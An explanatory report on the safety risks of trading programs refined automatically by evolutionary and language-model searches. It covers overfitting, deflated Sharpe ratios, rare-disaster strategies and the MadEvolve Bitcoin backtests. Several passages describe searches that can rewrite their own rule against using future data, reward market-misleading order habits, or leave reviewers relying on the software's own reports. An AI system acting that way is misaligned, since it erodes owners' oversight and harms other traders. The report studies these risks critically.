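# Safety risks of trading programs that are refined automatically, without human review

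## How trading programs are improved automatically

A trading program decides when to buy or sell an asset, such as a share or a currency, and how much. A person can write the program line by line or leave much of the work to a search. In *automated refinement*, software proposes changes to the program, scores each version on past prices, keeps the best and repeats the process from there, without a person reviewing each version. The pace alone makes review difficult. In *MadEvolve*, Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) rewrite one part of a Bitcoin trading program and tested 990 versions in 14.6 hours, or about one every 53 seconds.

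People disagree about whether this creates a safety problem, and they don't always have the same problem in mind. Some of the most prominent warnings come from the Bank of England. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, argued in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity (the ease of buying or selling without moving the price). *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the committee's own November assessment looked at what happens when many AI agents respond to similar information. Both warnings concern autonomous AI in general, and a program refined by search is at most one case of it.

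Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, think keeping someone accountable overall is more important than keeping a person inside the process. Researchers who build these searches have a more basic worry about whether the searches find anything real. Kvasiuk and colleagues describe this as a choice between research and "p-hacking", which means trying so many ideas that a few pass the test by luck. A program that passed by luck can lose its owner's money even if it doesn't misbehave.

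### From prices to orders

The program that Kvasiuk and colleagues started from is a fair specimen of what such software does. Its data are one-minute summaries of Bitcoin trading: the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices, and the volume. From recent price changes it computes a *signal*, here a forecast of the next change. The signal then sets a *position*, the amount of Bitcoin to hold. For purchases the formula is

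q = A × (α − f) / σ

where q is the target position in dollars, α is the forecast, f is an allowance for fees, σ is the typical spread of the forecasts, and A is a constant that controls how boldly the program trades. Suppose A is $10,000, f is 0.03% and σ is 0.02%. A forecast rise of 0.05% gives a target of $10,000, and a forecast of 0.07% gives $20,000. A mirror-image formula, with f added instead of subtracted, governs sales. Between the two targets the program does nothing, since the forecast gain is too small to justify the fee.

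The last step turns the target into an *order*, an instruction to the exchange. This program uses limit orders, which set the worst price it will accept. It offers to buy slightly below the current price and waits to see whether the price falls that far. All of these stages are code, so a search can alter any of them.

### Backtests and scores

A *backtest* simulates how a program would have traded on past prices. In the Bitcoin experiment, the simulator steps through history one minute at a time. The program sets a trade size and a price. The simulator then checks whether the market reached that price during the minute, updates the holdings, and replaces the old order with a new one. At the end, it adds up the profit after costs.

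*Market impact* is the price change that a trader's own orders cause. This cost is hard to simulate because a backtest replays fixed prices, which simulated orders can't change. Kvasiuk and colleagues subtract an estimated penalty that grows with trade size to the power 1.5, so a trade four times as large has eight times the impact cost. They still call their set-up "far from being realistic", partly because their prices blend several exchanges.

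The search scores and selects programs on a stretch of past data called the *design window*. Other past data, the *held-out window*, must be kept out of the search and used to test the chosen program. (Papers often call these "validation" and "test" data, or "in-sample" and "out-of-sample" data.) In the Bitcoin experiment, the design window was 2024 and the held-out window ran from January to 10 October 2025. The separation is easy to break. If someone restarts the search because they dislike the held-out result, the held-out window has started to influence the design.

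Profit alone doesn't show how much an account's value fluctuated along the way, and two other measures are common in this literature. The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. A program that earns 0.05% a day above that rate, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.05. Multiplying by the square root of 252, roughly the number of trading days in a year, gives an annualised ratio of about 0.8. A *drawdown* is the fall in an account's value from a peak to the next low. An account that rises to $120,000 and then falls to $90,000 has had a drawdown of 25%.

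### One round of the search

The rule below is to own shares when the price is above its recent average. It follows an example in *Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules* (Allen and Karjalainen, 1999).

```
average = mean of the last 50 closing prices
if today's close > average:
    hold 100 shares
else:
    hold 0 shares
```

A round begins when the search picks this program as the parent. Suppose the program made $4,000 in its backtest, with a worst drawdown of $1,500. The search makes two altered copies, or mutations. One changes the 50 in the first line to 20, so the program reacts faster, trades more often and pays more in fees. The other changes 100 shares to 300. In the backtest, the faster version makes $3,100 and the 300-share version makes $12,000. If the *fitness function*, the score used to rank programs, is simulated profit, the search discards the faster version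 and uses the 300-share version as the parent for the next round.

The large version forecasts no better than the original. It makes the same bets with three times the money, which has tripled its worst drawdown to $4,500. If the owner had chosen the Sharpe ratio as the fitness function, the two versions would have tied, because scaling every trade by the same factor leaves that ratio unchanged. But a program can raise its Sharpe ratio by making only the trades that look safest, so Kvasiuk and colleagues rejected that measure and used profit after estimated market impact instead.

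*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of programs instead of a single parent, and it can combine programs as well as alter them. Allen and Karjalainen illustrate this by combining the moving-average rule with a rule that buys when the price exceeds its highest close of the past 30 days. The resulting rule buys only when both conditions hold.

The round is much the same when a language model supplies the changes. The *MadEvolve* software selects a parent program and a few other successful programs for inspiration, then sends them to the model with the parent's scores. The model returns an edit or a complete rewrite, and the software backtests it and stores the result. Markers in the source code show which part the model may change, and that part excludes the simulator and the profit accounting.

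### From random trees to language models

Economists tried this on trading rules in the 1990s with *genetic programming*, a form of evolutionary search that represents each program as a tree of operations. Allen and Karjalainen applied it to daily prices of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1928 to 1995. Each trial began with 500 random rules. The search created new rules from the better ones and replaced worse ones with them, 500 times per generation, for up to 50 generations. After each generation, it tested the current best rule on the two years after the training data and saved it if it did better than the previously saved rule. A hundred trials produced 89 rules. After trading costs of 0.25% each way, their average return in the held-out years was about two percentage points a year lower than the return from holding the index.

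Currencies looked more promising. Neely, Weller and Dittmar (1996), in *Is Technical Analysis in the Foreign Exchange Market Profitable?*, evolved rules for six exchange rates on data from 1975 to 1980, and over the next fifteen years the rules earned an average of 2.87% a year above the interest rate. Of the hundred rules for the dollar against the German mark, only four lost money in the held-out period, but one of them had ranked first during selection. Neely and Weller (1999), in *Intraday Technical Trading in the Foreign Exchange Market*, found no excess profit from rules evolved to trade within the day, once they allowed for realistic costs and trading hours. Neely, Weller and Ulrich (2009), in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, retested published currency rules on newer data and concluded that the early profits had been real but that those of the simplest rules had vanished by the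 early 1990s.

Practitioners also used evolutionary methods. The Californian firm First Quadrant used them to build models for the roughly $5 billion it managed, and its research director, David Leinweber, credited them with an extra $25 million for clients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Darwinian Software Being Tested as Survival Aid in Investment Jungle* (1994). Leinweber and Aronson (2009), in *Nerds on Wall Street*, explain that the method was attractive because it was "payoff driven", meaning that it accepts almost any form of model and works directly on the result the investor wants. The same chapter opens with the warning "Be careful what you ask for", and Leinweber recalls that the models made money in some countries and not in others. The firm had tried to avoid fitting its models to chance patterns, but Leinweber and Aronson write that "the market has only one past, and we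 knew what it was".

All of these searches altered programs blindly, and a random change to a working rule usually does nothing or breaks it. A language model can instead read the code and propose a change for a reason. Google DeepMind says in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that its own 2023 work was the first to use language models to write code for this sort of discovery on an open scientific problem. Researchers soon applied this method to finance. *QuantEvolve* (2025) uses several cooperating language-model agents to evolve whole trading strategies, and keeps the best performer of each behavioural type so that the population stays varied. Sharma and Shroff (2026), in *AlgoEvolve*, require the model to write its reasoning before its code, for example that the last version traded too often and needs a filter. In one of their runs, an early program sold whenever a single momentum indicator passed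 70. Later versions added conditions until the programs stopped trading altogether, and by the twentieth generation the rule had become a weighted score of several indicators.

Two unrelated systems are called AlphaEvolve. *AlphaEvolve* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a finance method that evolves stock-prediction formulas by random mutation, without a language model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is a general coding agent that inspired *MadEvolve* and *AlgoEvolve*. Google has sold it to businesses generally since July 2026, and Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, suggest that financial firms use it to evolve their risk models.

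### Four degrees of automation

A program cannot hurt anyone while it runs only in a backtest. The risk depends on what happens during or after the search, and "without human review" can describe several quite different arrangements.

In *approved search*, software generates and tests the versions, and a person decides whether the best one may trade. That decision is a *human checkpoint*, meaning that the process cannot continue until a person approves. The protection it provides depends on what the person examines. *MadEvolve* writes a report on its best program that includes the program's ancestry and an explanation of its changes. Kvasiuk and colleagues found such reports invaluable for telling a real idea from a lucky fit, but a reviewer who reads only the report is relying on the software's own description of the program.

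With *automatic deployment*, the winning program starts trading without human approval. People still choose the fitness function, the data and the trading limits in advance. Sharma and Shroff simulate this without real money. Their system searches for a program using data from recent days, runs the winner on the period that follows, then moves the window forward and searches again.

*Live rewriting* goes further by changing the program while it is trading. The new version inherits the old one's holdings and unfilled orders, which its backtest may not have included. Live profits can also count toward the score, in which case selection can reward a program for how its own orders move prices. This cannot happen in a test that replays recorded prices. Many systems that appear to rewrite themselves only update their memory within a fixed design. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026),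 a survey of 185 studies, distinguishes these from "structural self-evolution", in which the agent changes its strategy code or its procedure for updating itself. Memory-only agents are not examples of automated refinement, since their programs stay the same.

A *self-modifying search* rewrites its own search instructions or its own scoring rule. *AlgoEvolve* rewrites its instructions. A second language model reads a report on the last search and rewrites one of four parts of the first model's instructions. One of those parts contains prohibitions, and Sharma and Shroff give the example of a ban on using information from the future. The loop can therefore rewrite a rule against cheating, though that rule is not the only safeguard, since the backtest software also withholds future returns and the scoring rule stays fixed. Self-modification can accompany any of the other arrangements, so a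 person might well approve the winner of a search whose instructions no person has read since the first day.

### Four kinds of harm

*Loss to the owner* is the most obvious harm. The program does worse with real money than it did in the backtest, or it takes risks that the score ignored. This can happen without a bug or an unusual market event, as it did on paper with the evolved dollar–mark rule, which ranked first in selection and then lost money over the next fifteen years.

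*Harm to other traders* means profiting unfairly at their expense. It includes market manipulation, which is trading or placing orders to mislead others about supply, demand or price, and tacit collusion, in which competitors, without any agreement, earn more than competition would allow. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who chase rising prices. That research is about AI traders in general, not programs refined by search.

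*Market instability* means violent price swings or a sudden shortage of people willing to trade, and it can arise even if each program is sensible by itself. In the old currency experiments, Neely and colleagues compared the signals of a hundred dollar–mark rules, each evolved in a separate search. Most of the time, at least 90% of the rules agreed, and they tended to switch sides together. The dollar–yen rules often split about evenly, so agreement is not inevitable. All hundred dollar–mark searches also used the same data and fitness function, which rival firms would not. Still, if many owners ran similar searches on similar prices, they could end up selling at the same moment without knowing it.

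*Loss of understanding or control* means that the owner can no longer explain or predict what the program does, or stop it safely. Google DeepMind counts readable code among the advantages of its coding agent, and a trading rule in plain code is easier to inspect than a neural network, but it can still be hard to understand. Allen and Karjalainen found that their evolved rules contained so much redundant material that nobody could judge a rule's complexity by looking at it. Neely and colleagues worked through one currency rule with 71 elements and found that it meant only "buy if the lower of the last two days' rates is above the 250-day average". They could not simplify some of the other rules at all. Stopping a program is also difficult because switching it off does not sell what it holds. Someone then has to decide what to do with those positions, and they may not understand the program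 that took them.

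## Why automatic selection favours misleading and risky programs

An owner who lets a search choose a trading program relies on the score to separate good programs from bad ones. The top-scoring program may forecast prices well, but it may also have been lucky in the design window or have taken a risk that happened not to materialise there. A researcher who tries a thousand ideas by hand has the same problem. Automated refinement makes it easy to try that many, and it removes the person who might have asked why the top program scored so well.

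### The best of many worthless programs

If none of the programs in a search can forecast anything, each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Their measured ratios over one year of data will still vary, roughly following a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. About one program in six will show a ratio above 1 by luck, and the search will keep the program with the highest ratio.

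How good the winner looks depends on N, the number of programs. The share of a bell curve above a high value x shrinks roughly in line with e^(−x²/2), so about N × e^(−x²/2) of the programs should beat x. That number drops to one when x = √(2 ln N), which puts the winner somewhere near there. The estimate is a little too high, and Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a closer one:

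expected best ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability p, e is 2.718, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. For 1,000 programs the two Z⁻¹ terms are 3.09 and 3.38, so the expected best is 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38, or about 3.3. The same calculation for other cases gives these annualised Sharpe ratios, all for programs with no ability:

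| Independent programs | 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

For comparison, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, imagined analysts who always knew which half of the American companies in each industry would do better over the coming year. Buying shares in those companies and betting against the rest from 1981 to 1999, with equal money in each industry, would have produced a Sharpe ratio of 4.26. After one year, the luckiest of 10,000 worthless programs has a Sharpe ratio nearly as high.

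A longer design window helps because the noise in an annualised Sharpe ratio shrinks with the square root of the number of years. Bailey and colleagues used this to calculate the minimum backtest length for a given number of tries. With five years of data, the best of 45 independent programs with no ability will have, on average, a ratio of 1. With 1,000 such programs, it takes about eleven years of data to keep the average best ratio down to 1. More frequent prices don't help. A year of Bitcoin trading contains over half a million one-minute prices, but a worthless program's annualised ratio is just as noisy whether its owner computes it from one-minute or daily prices.

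The table assumes independent programs, but an evolutionary search produces programs that closely resemble each other. The 100-share and 300-share rules in the earlier example always have the same Sharpe ratio, so they count as one try. *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) suggests a simple model of a strategy search in which every pair of strategies has the same correlation. If that correlation is 0.9, the expected best Sharpe ratio among 1,000 worthless programs after a year falls from 3.3 to about 1.0, which is what four independent programs would give. However, the programs still share some luck, so if the year happened to suit them, all 1,000 will look good.

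Real searches differ from this because they produce many close variants of a few ideas. López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, therefore group the programs whose returns move together and count the groups. A simpler method is to count every program and accept a figure that is too strict, as *VST* (2026) does for 852 related portfolios.

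However, counting trials can understate how far an evolutionary search has fitted the past, because the formula treats the N programs as fixed in advance, whereas the search builds each new program on earlier scores. For example, a program might be just a list of 250 instructions, one per trading day, to bet on a rise or a fall. The search flips one instruction at a time and keeps the flip if profit goes up. After 250 tests every instruction is right, and the backtest shows a Sharpe ratio of about 21, compared with about 2.8 for the best of 250 independent tries. The list is worthless on new data. Nobody would deploy such an obvious list of answers, but a filter that happens to skip one bad week in March fits the past in the same way on a small scale, and a search can add such filters one after another.

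### Discounting the winner's score

The ordinary test of a trading record checks whether its Sharpe ratio is convincingly above zero. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, replaced zero with the ratio that the best of N worthless programs would be likely to show. Their *deflated Sharpe ratio* is

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) ]

SR is the winner's ratio per period (per day, for daily returns), and T is the number of returns. SR₀ is the bar, which equals the expected-best formula multiplied by the standard deviation of the ratios across all the trials. g₃ and g₄ are the skewness and kurtosis of the winner's returns, and they lower the result when large losses are more common than a bell curve would predict. Φ turns the expression into a confidence level between 0 and 1, which López de Prado and Lewis require to be more than 0.95.

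Suppose the best of 100 independent tries has an annualised ratio of 3.0 over one year, with daily returns that follow a bell curve. The bar is about 2.5, and the deflated ratio is 0.68, so the program fails. If the owner had chosen that program in advance and tested no others, the bar would have been zero and the deflated ratio above 0.99. The program and its backtest are the same in both cases, but the best of 100 tries is more likely to look good by luck. Gencay (2026) therefore argues in *What survives honest evaluation?* that a hypothesis fixed in advance deserves a lower bar than the product of a broad search, unless the search result is corrected for the number of variants tried. The bar can be very high when the test period is short. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which had 545 logged trials and 139 test days, it was 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 annualised, far above what any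 of the strategies achieved.

All of this requires an accurate count of the versions tried. Bailey and colleagues complain that researchers almost never report this number, which leaves investors unable to judge the result. Automation has an advantage over people here because software can log every version. In Gencay's system, every candidate passes through the same testing function, so none can go unlogged. An owner would still have to add to the count any runs they abandoned and restarted.

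A second method compares the programs with each other and needs no formula for the effect of luck. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines that probability as the chance that the best program in one sample does worse than the median program in another. To estimate it, the method divides the history into equal blocks, say 16, and forms every possible split into eight blocks for selection and eight for testing, which gives 12,870 splits. For each split, it finds the best program on the selection half and ranks it against the others on the testing half. The estimate is the share of splits in which that program ranks below the median. Bailey and colleagues would reject a selection process whose estimate exceeds the customary 5%.

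One test of the method used 1,000 days of random prices, which contained no real pattern. The best of 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on a fixed day of the month had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. Because the versions overlap so much, that is about what a hundred independent tries would give. The estimated probability of overfitting was 55%. When a real start-of-month effect was added to a new price series, the best version's ratio was not much higher, at 1.54, but the probability fell to 13%. The probability clearly distinguished the two cases, although the real effect would still have failed the 5% rule.

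This method is hard to apply to evolutionary search. Because each version builds on earlier ones, Bailey and colleagues want only the final program from each guided search to enter the comparison. A run of a thousand versions therefore supplies one entry, and the owner has to repeat the whole search many times to get a set of programs to rank. They also warn against using the search to minimise the probability of overfitting, since the search would then overfit that measure too.

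Neither method estimates how good the winner really is. Bailey and colleagues suspect that most impressive backtests combine a valid insight with some overfitting. If the programs' true annual ratios average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then after one year the real differences have a variance of 0.25 and the noise a variance of 1, so only a fifth of a program's measured distance from the average is real. The best of 1,000 independent programs would show a ratio of about 3.6 but have a true ratio of about 0.7. It would be better than most of its rivals, but an owner who believed the 3.6 would bet far too much on it. Pav simulated searches through 10 to 1,000 strategies and found that shrinking the winner's score towards the average, as in this example, often gave better estimates than subtracting the expected maximum.

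Automatic selection can also give worse results than picking programs at random. Bailey and colleagues simulated programs whose cumulative profits tended to drift back to a long-run level, and the best performers in the first half went on to do worst in the second. When they simulated profits without this tendency, the winners' later results averaged zero. This extra harm therefore depends on profits reversing, but selection inflates the winners' scores either way.

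### Steady gains and a rare disaster

The effects of luck with everyday fluctuations average out as data accumulate, but a program can avoid a rare event for years by luck. A program that gains 0.5% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 60% in the other has an average result of 0.99 × 0.5% − 0.01 × 60%, a loss of about 0.1% a month. Yet it has a 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, chance of going five years without a bad month. In that case the backtest shows sixty gains in a row, a total return of 35% and no drawdown. The Sharpe ratio is infinite because the returns never vary. A sound program that earned the same 35% with a few losing months would rank below it on any score that rewards smoothness.

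Searching among many programs makes a clean record even more likely. If ten such programs have disasters independently of one another, the chance that at least one goes five years without a disaster is above 99.9%, and selection keeps a program that did. If all ten would collapse in the same market panic, they all look safe in a window without one, and correcting for the number of tries won't reveal the danger. The deflated Sharpe ratio's adjustment for skewness doesn't help either, because it uses only the returns in that window.

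The classic way to build such a record is to sell insurance. A *put option* gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, so it pays off when the market falls. Whoever sells the option collects a small premium each month and pays out heavily in a crash. Goetzmann and colleagues found that the strategy with the highest expected Sharpe ratio for a manager with no forecasting skill has this same pattern of regular modest profits and an occasional crash. In one of their examples, a share index has a Sharpe ratio of 0.63. Selling the right options at two different prices raises it to 0.74, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.75, without any forecast of the index.

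They also found a trick that needs no options. A manager who has done badly so far can raise the expected ratio for the whole period by borrowing and betting more from then on. This takes only a few lines of code, and in a calm window it may never cause a noticeable loss.

Goetzmann and colleagues cite Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry" in 1998. It appears to have sold put options on American share indices, and its manager reportedly said that it could lose money only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund. People designed that fund, and Goetzmann and colleagues were writing about managers who might game a performance measure on purpose. Automated refinement can produce similar strategies without any intent to mislead. If an edit makes a program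 sell insurance against crashes or raise its bets after losses, and the test period contains no crash, the edit improves the score and the search builds on it. This follows from how selection works, but it doesn't show how often real searches produce such programs.

A better performance measure reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007) reports that managers could game the popular measures even when trading was expensive. It also describes the conditions under which a manipulation-proof measure exists. Such a measure resembles the investor's average satisfaction with each return, with large losses weighted heavily, so the month with the 60% loss would lower the score severely. But the measure is still calculated from past returns, so sixty months without a large loss would score well.

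### What the score leaves out

The insurance-selling program ruins its owner, who therefore has a reason to look for the danger. Nobody running the search has the same reason to look for harm to other people. A fitness function based on simulated profit measures only the owner's account, so it does not count other people's losses.

In a backtest, a program neither gains nor loses by misleading other traders, so a habit such as placing and cancelling thousands of orders can survive in the code because the simulator does not penalise it. Once the program trades for real, those orders reach other people. If live profits then feed back into the score, money made by misleading someone counts the same as money made by forecasting. The score also omits fines and trading bans unless someone adds them, because they do not appear in past prices.

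Backtests also omit the market's reaction to the program's own trades, or only estimate it. Kvasiuk and colleagues regard this as the main danger when a search redesigns how a program places and sizes its orders. Without a realistic allowance for market impact, they warn, the search will settle on positions that are far too large. Even a modest error in the allowance matters. Suppose that the gross gain rises in proportion to trade size and the impact cost rises with size to the power 1.5, as in their simulator. At the most profitable size, impact then consumes two-thirds of the gross gain. If the real impact is twice the estimate, it consumes four-thirds, and the program loses as much as the backtest showed it earning.

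A successful strategy also weakens the price pattern it exploits, and replaying old prices cannot reproduce this effect. According to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), a strategy can pass every correction for multiple testing and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio in different backtest software.

### How far the replies go

Kvasiuk and colleagues object to treating a language-model search as blind sampling. They argue that the search can use the research literature to choose changes, so its candidates should be better than random ones. If they are right, the winning program should be considerably better too. In the earlier example, raising the average candidate's true ratio from zero to 0.5 would raise the winner's from about 0.7 to about 1.2. They propose testing this by tracking held-out results as the design score climbs. Held-out results should also rise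 if the search is making real discoveries, but stay flat or get worse if it is only fitting noise.

A stated reason for a trading program is, by itself, weak evidence that the program is good. The QuantEvolve paper acknowledges that it did not formally check whether its system's hypotheses reflected established theory or rationalised patterns already found in the data. Good reasoning doesn't protect against rare disasters either. Selling options can lead to rare but very large losses, yet it is a standard strategy with a respectable rationale, so a language model trained on financial writing might propose it sooner than a random search would find it.

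Testing on fresh data deals with luck more directly. If the owner tests the single winner once on data that played no part in the search, the result is fair no matter how many programs the search tried. Bailey and colleagues are sceptical of testing on held-out periods because the method ignores the number of tries, and because experienced researchers already know what happened in those years. Their first objection matters most when testing is part of the loop. If software tests each new winner at the usual 5% level and deploys whatever passes, it will deploy one in every twenty worthless winners on average.

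Truly new data also arrive slowly. By Gencay's calculation, a strategy with a respectable true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of held-out data before its record is statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual significance level. A year of trial trading would reveal little, because the program that eventually loses 60% has an 89% chance of getting through that year without a bad month.

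Including risk and costs in the score handles dangers that somebody has thought of and that appear in the data or the simulator. A penalty for drawdowns would have counted against the 300-share rule, whose worst fall was three times the original's. It would not affect the rare-loss program if the test period contained no such loss. To guard against that program, the owner has to test it in an invented crash or restrict what it may trade, much as Goetzmann and colleagues suggest limiting the use of options when investors judge managers by their Sharpe ratios. The score could also include harm to others, but a replay of old prices contains no other traders, so the designer would first have to simulate them and decide how much their losses count.

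## Backtest experiments with evolved trading programs

Researchers can't tell by arithmetic whether the winning program from a search is useful as well as lucky, so they test it on held-out data. *Trading Strategy Optimization via Textual Gradient* (2026) says that later studies of evolved rules paid more attention to trading costs and held-out data because flexible searches fit past data so easily.

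Tests of trading with language models have been less careful. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers on the subject, most of them about trading agents in general rather than automated refinement. Of these, 75 included a trading test, and the median test covered 12 months. Among those 75 papers, 51% deducted no trading costs and only 9% adjusted the result for the number of versions tried. Another 23 reported a number of trials, but 13 of those counted only repeat runs of a single configuration, which doesn't show how many different versions were tried. Zhang used language models to classify the papers and sells research tools in this field, but the quotations behind every judgement are public.

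### Rewriting a Bitcoin program

Kvasiuk and colleagues ran five searches on the Bitcoin program described earlier, which produced 4,559 new versions in all. In each search, language models could rewrite a different part of the program. Four of the searches aimed for profit after estimated market impact, and their winners did as follows:

| Part rewritten | Sharpe ratio, 2024 (design) | Sharpe ratio, 2025 (held out) | Profit, 2025 | Volume in 2024, relative to the original |
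|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original program) | 4.81 | 3.82 | $47,000 | 1 |
| Position size | 4.83 | 4.45 | $271,000 | 6.6 |
| Order placement | 6.49 | 5.12 | $1,205,000 | 20.5 |
| Position size and order placement | 6.51 | 5.11 | $473,000 | 8.9 |
| Whole system, including the forecast's inputs | 8.85 | 5.65 | $724,000 | 14.6 |

Every winner beat the original program on held-out data. With 283 held-out days, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.1. The programs traded the same market, so the differences between their ratios are less noisy than the ratios themselves. Even so, the position-size search's gain of 0.6 is weak evidence, while the whole-system search's gain of 1.8 is more convincing.

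The whole-system search's results also fell the most between the two windows. Its winning program kept 39% of its design-window profit, compared with 57% for the original program, and its win rate fell from 69% to 50%. Its worst held-out drawdown was $70,000, against $8,000 for the original. This drawdown was a smaller share of its profit than before, but an owner with a fixed amount of capital would have to survive a loss more than eight times as large as with the original program.

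Kvasiuk and colleagues also recorded how the leading program at each point in this search would have done in 2025. Held-out profit mostly rose with the design score. But around the 109th program, the leader was a program that lost money on held-out data, and it led until the 135th program replaced it. If the search had stopped in between and deployed its leader automatically, it would have put a losing program into the market. The design score would not have revealed the problem, since it had just reached a new high.

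Small changes to the set-up also affected the results. In a simpler search with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a run of 200 proposed changes raised held-out profit from $47,000 to $340,000, although the held-out Sharpe ratio fell from 3.82 to 3.54. Another run of the same length with a slightly different prompt raised held-out profit by only 44%.

### A better forecast that made less money

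The remaining search rewrote only the inputs to the price forecast and scored them on accuracy. It expanded three inputs to 77 and roughly doubled the share of price variation that the forecast explained, from 0.21% to 0.43% on the design window and from 0.17% to 0.34% on held-out data. The improvement was tiny in absolute terms, but it carried over to new data. Kvasiuk and colleagues then connected the new forecaster to the original trading rules, first with the default settings and then with retuned ones:

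| Settings and window | Profit, original forecaster | Profit, evolved forecaster | Worst drawdown, original | Worst drawdown, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, design | $83,000 | $207,000 | $9,000 | $7,000 |
| Default, held out | $47,000 | $28,000 | $8,000 | $49,000 |
| Retuned, design | $225,000 | $731,000 | $7,000 | $14,000 |
| Retuned, held out | $103,000 | $160,000 | $17,000 | $88,000 |

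With the default settings, the evolved forecaster earned 2.5 times as much as the original on the design window, with a smaller drawdown. On held-out data, it earned 59% as much, with a drawdown six times as large.

Kvasiuk and colleagues blame a mismatch of scale. The new forecasts varied about five times as much as the old ones, but the trading rules kept settings that suited the old forecasts. In the simplified code that accompanies the paper, the default fee allowance is 0.005%, about 1.6 times the typical spread of the old forecasts, so the program ignored most of them. The same allowance was a third of the typical spread of the new forecasts, so the program would act on quite ordinary ones. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same mismatch existed in 2024, when the backtest looked excellent.

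For each forecaster, retuning tested 120 combinations of eight settings on the design window. Afterwards, the evolved forecaster earned 1.55 times as much as the original on held-out data, and both had a Sharpe ratio of 4.15. But the evolved forecaster's drawdown was still five times the original's and six times its own drawdown in the design-window backtest. An owner who had set aside only enough money to cover the backtest drawdown would have run out.

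The forecaster from the Claude Code search was also more accurate on both windows, but with the default settings it lost $27,000 on held-out data. After retuning, it earned $235,000 with a drawdown of only $20,000, so a better forecast doesn't have to come with a large drawdown. In both cases, though, an automatic process that adopted the new forecaster for its accuracy and left the rest of the program unchanged would have made the owner worse off.

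### Better trading or just bigger trades?

Profit can rise simply because a program trades more, as it did for the 300-share rule described earlier. Kvasiuk and colleagues checked for this by estimating what the original program would have earned with every trade k times as large:

profit = k × F − k^1.5 × I

In 2024 the original program's profit before market impact, F, was about $99,000, and its impact cost, I, was about $16,000. The order-placement winner traded 20.5 times the original volume. At that volume the original program would have earned about $530,000, whereas the winner earned $2.24 million. On held-out data, all four winners earned more than the scaled-up original, by factors of 1.2 to 2.9.

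This check sets k to the volume the evolved program traded, but an owner enlarging the original would pick the most profitable size. By the same formula, that size is about 17 times the original and would have earned roughly $550,000 in 2024 and $400,000 in 2025. The position-size search tested 990 versions to find a program that earned $533,000 and $271,000. The formula ignores the program's limit on its holdings, and impact would have cancelled most of the enlarged program's gross profit and lowered its Sharpe ratio. Even so, enlarging the original could account for all of the extra profit from that search. The other three winners earned more than $400,000 on held-out data, so their trading rules must have improved as well, at least in the simulator.

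### Testing the case against luck

Kvasiuk and colleagues argue that their gains reflect research, not luck. In one argument, they consider a search that finds no real improvements, so each version's profit varies randomly around the original's $83,000 with a standard deviation of $17,000. The best of 335 such versions would earn about $141,000. The whole-system winner earned $1.85 million, 103 standard deviations above the original.

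That comparison proves little, because the imaginary versions all trade at the original size. Making every trade 17 times as large would be enough to raise the original program's result by 27 standard deviations. The Sharpe ratio is a fairer measure, and the gap is much narrower on it. The whole-system search raised the design-window ratio by 4.0. If its 743 versions had been independent and no better than the original, the best would have gained about 3.2 by luck. Luck probably contributed less than that, since the versions resembled one another and the search selected them on profit.

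Their other argument is stronger, because a program that merely got lucky in 2024 should do no better than the original in 2025, and all four winners beat it. The only doubt is whether the 2025 data had already influenced the design of the search. Early pilot runs fitted the design window well but failed out of sample, so Kvasiuk and colleagues limited the number of adjustable settings, typically to between 15 and 20. If the pilots failed on the same 2025 data, those data influenced that limit.

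A held-out test also can't expose a mistake that both windows share. In this simulator, an order to buy fills completely, at its limit price, whenever the lowest price of the minute is below that limit. Suppose the program offers to buy $100,000 of Bitcoin at $60,000 each. Someone sells $500 worth at $59,999, and then the price rises. The simulator fills the whole $100,000 order. A real exchange would probably fill a small fraction of it, or none if other buyers were ahead. Because these brief dips are the most profitable moments to buy, the assumption inflates profit on the most profitable trades. The largest profit in the experiment came from rewriting order placement, the part of the program that depends most on this assumption.

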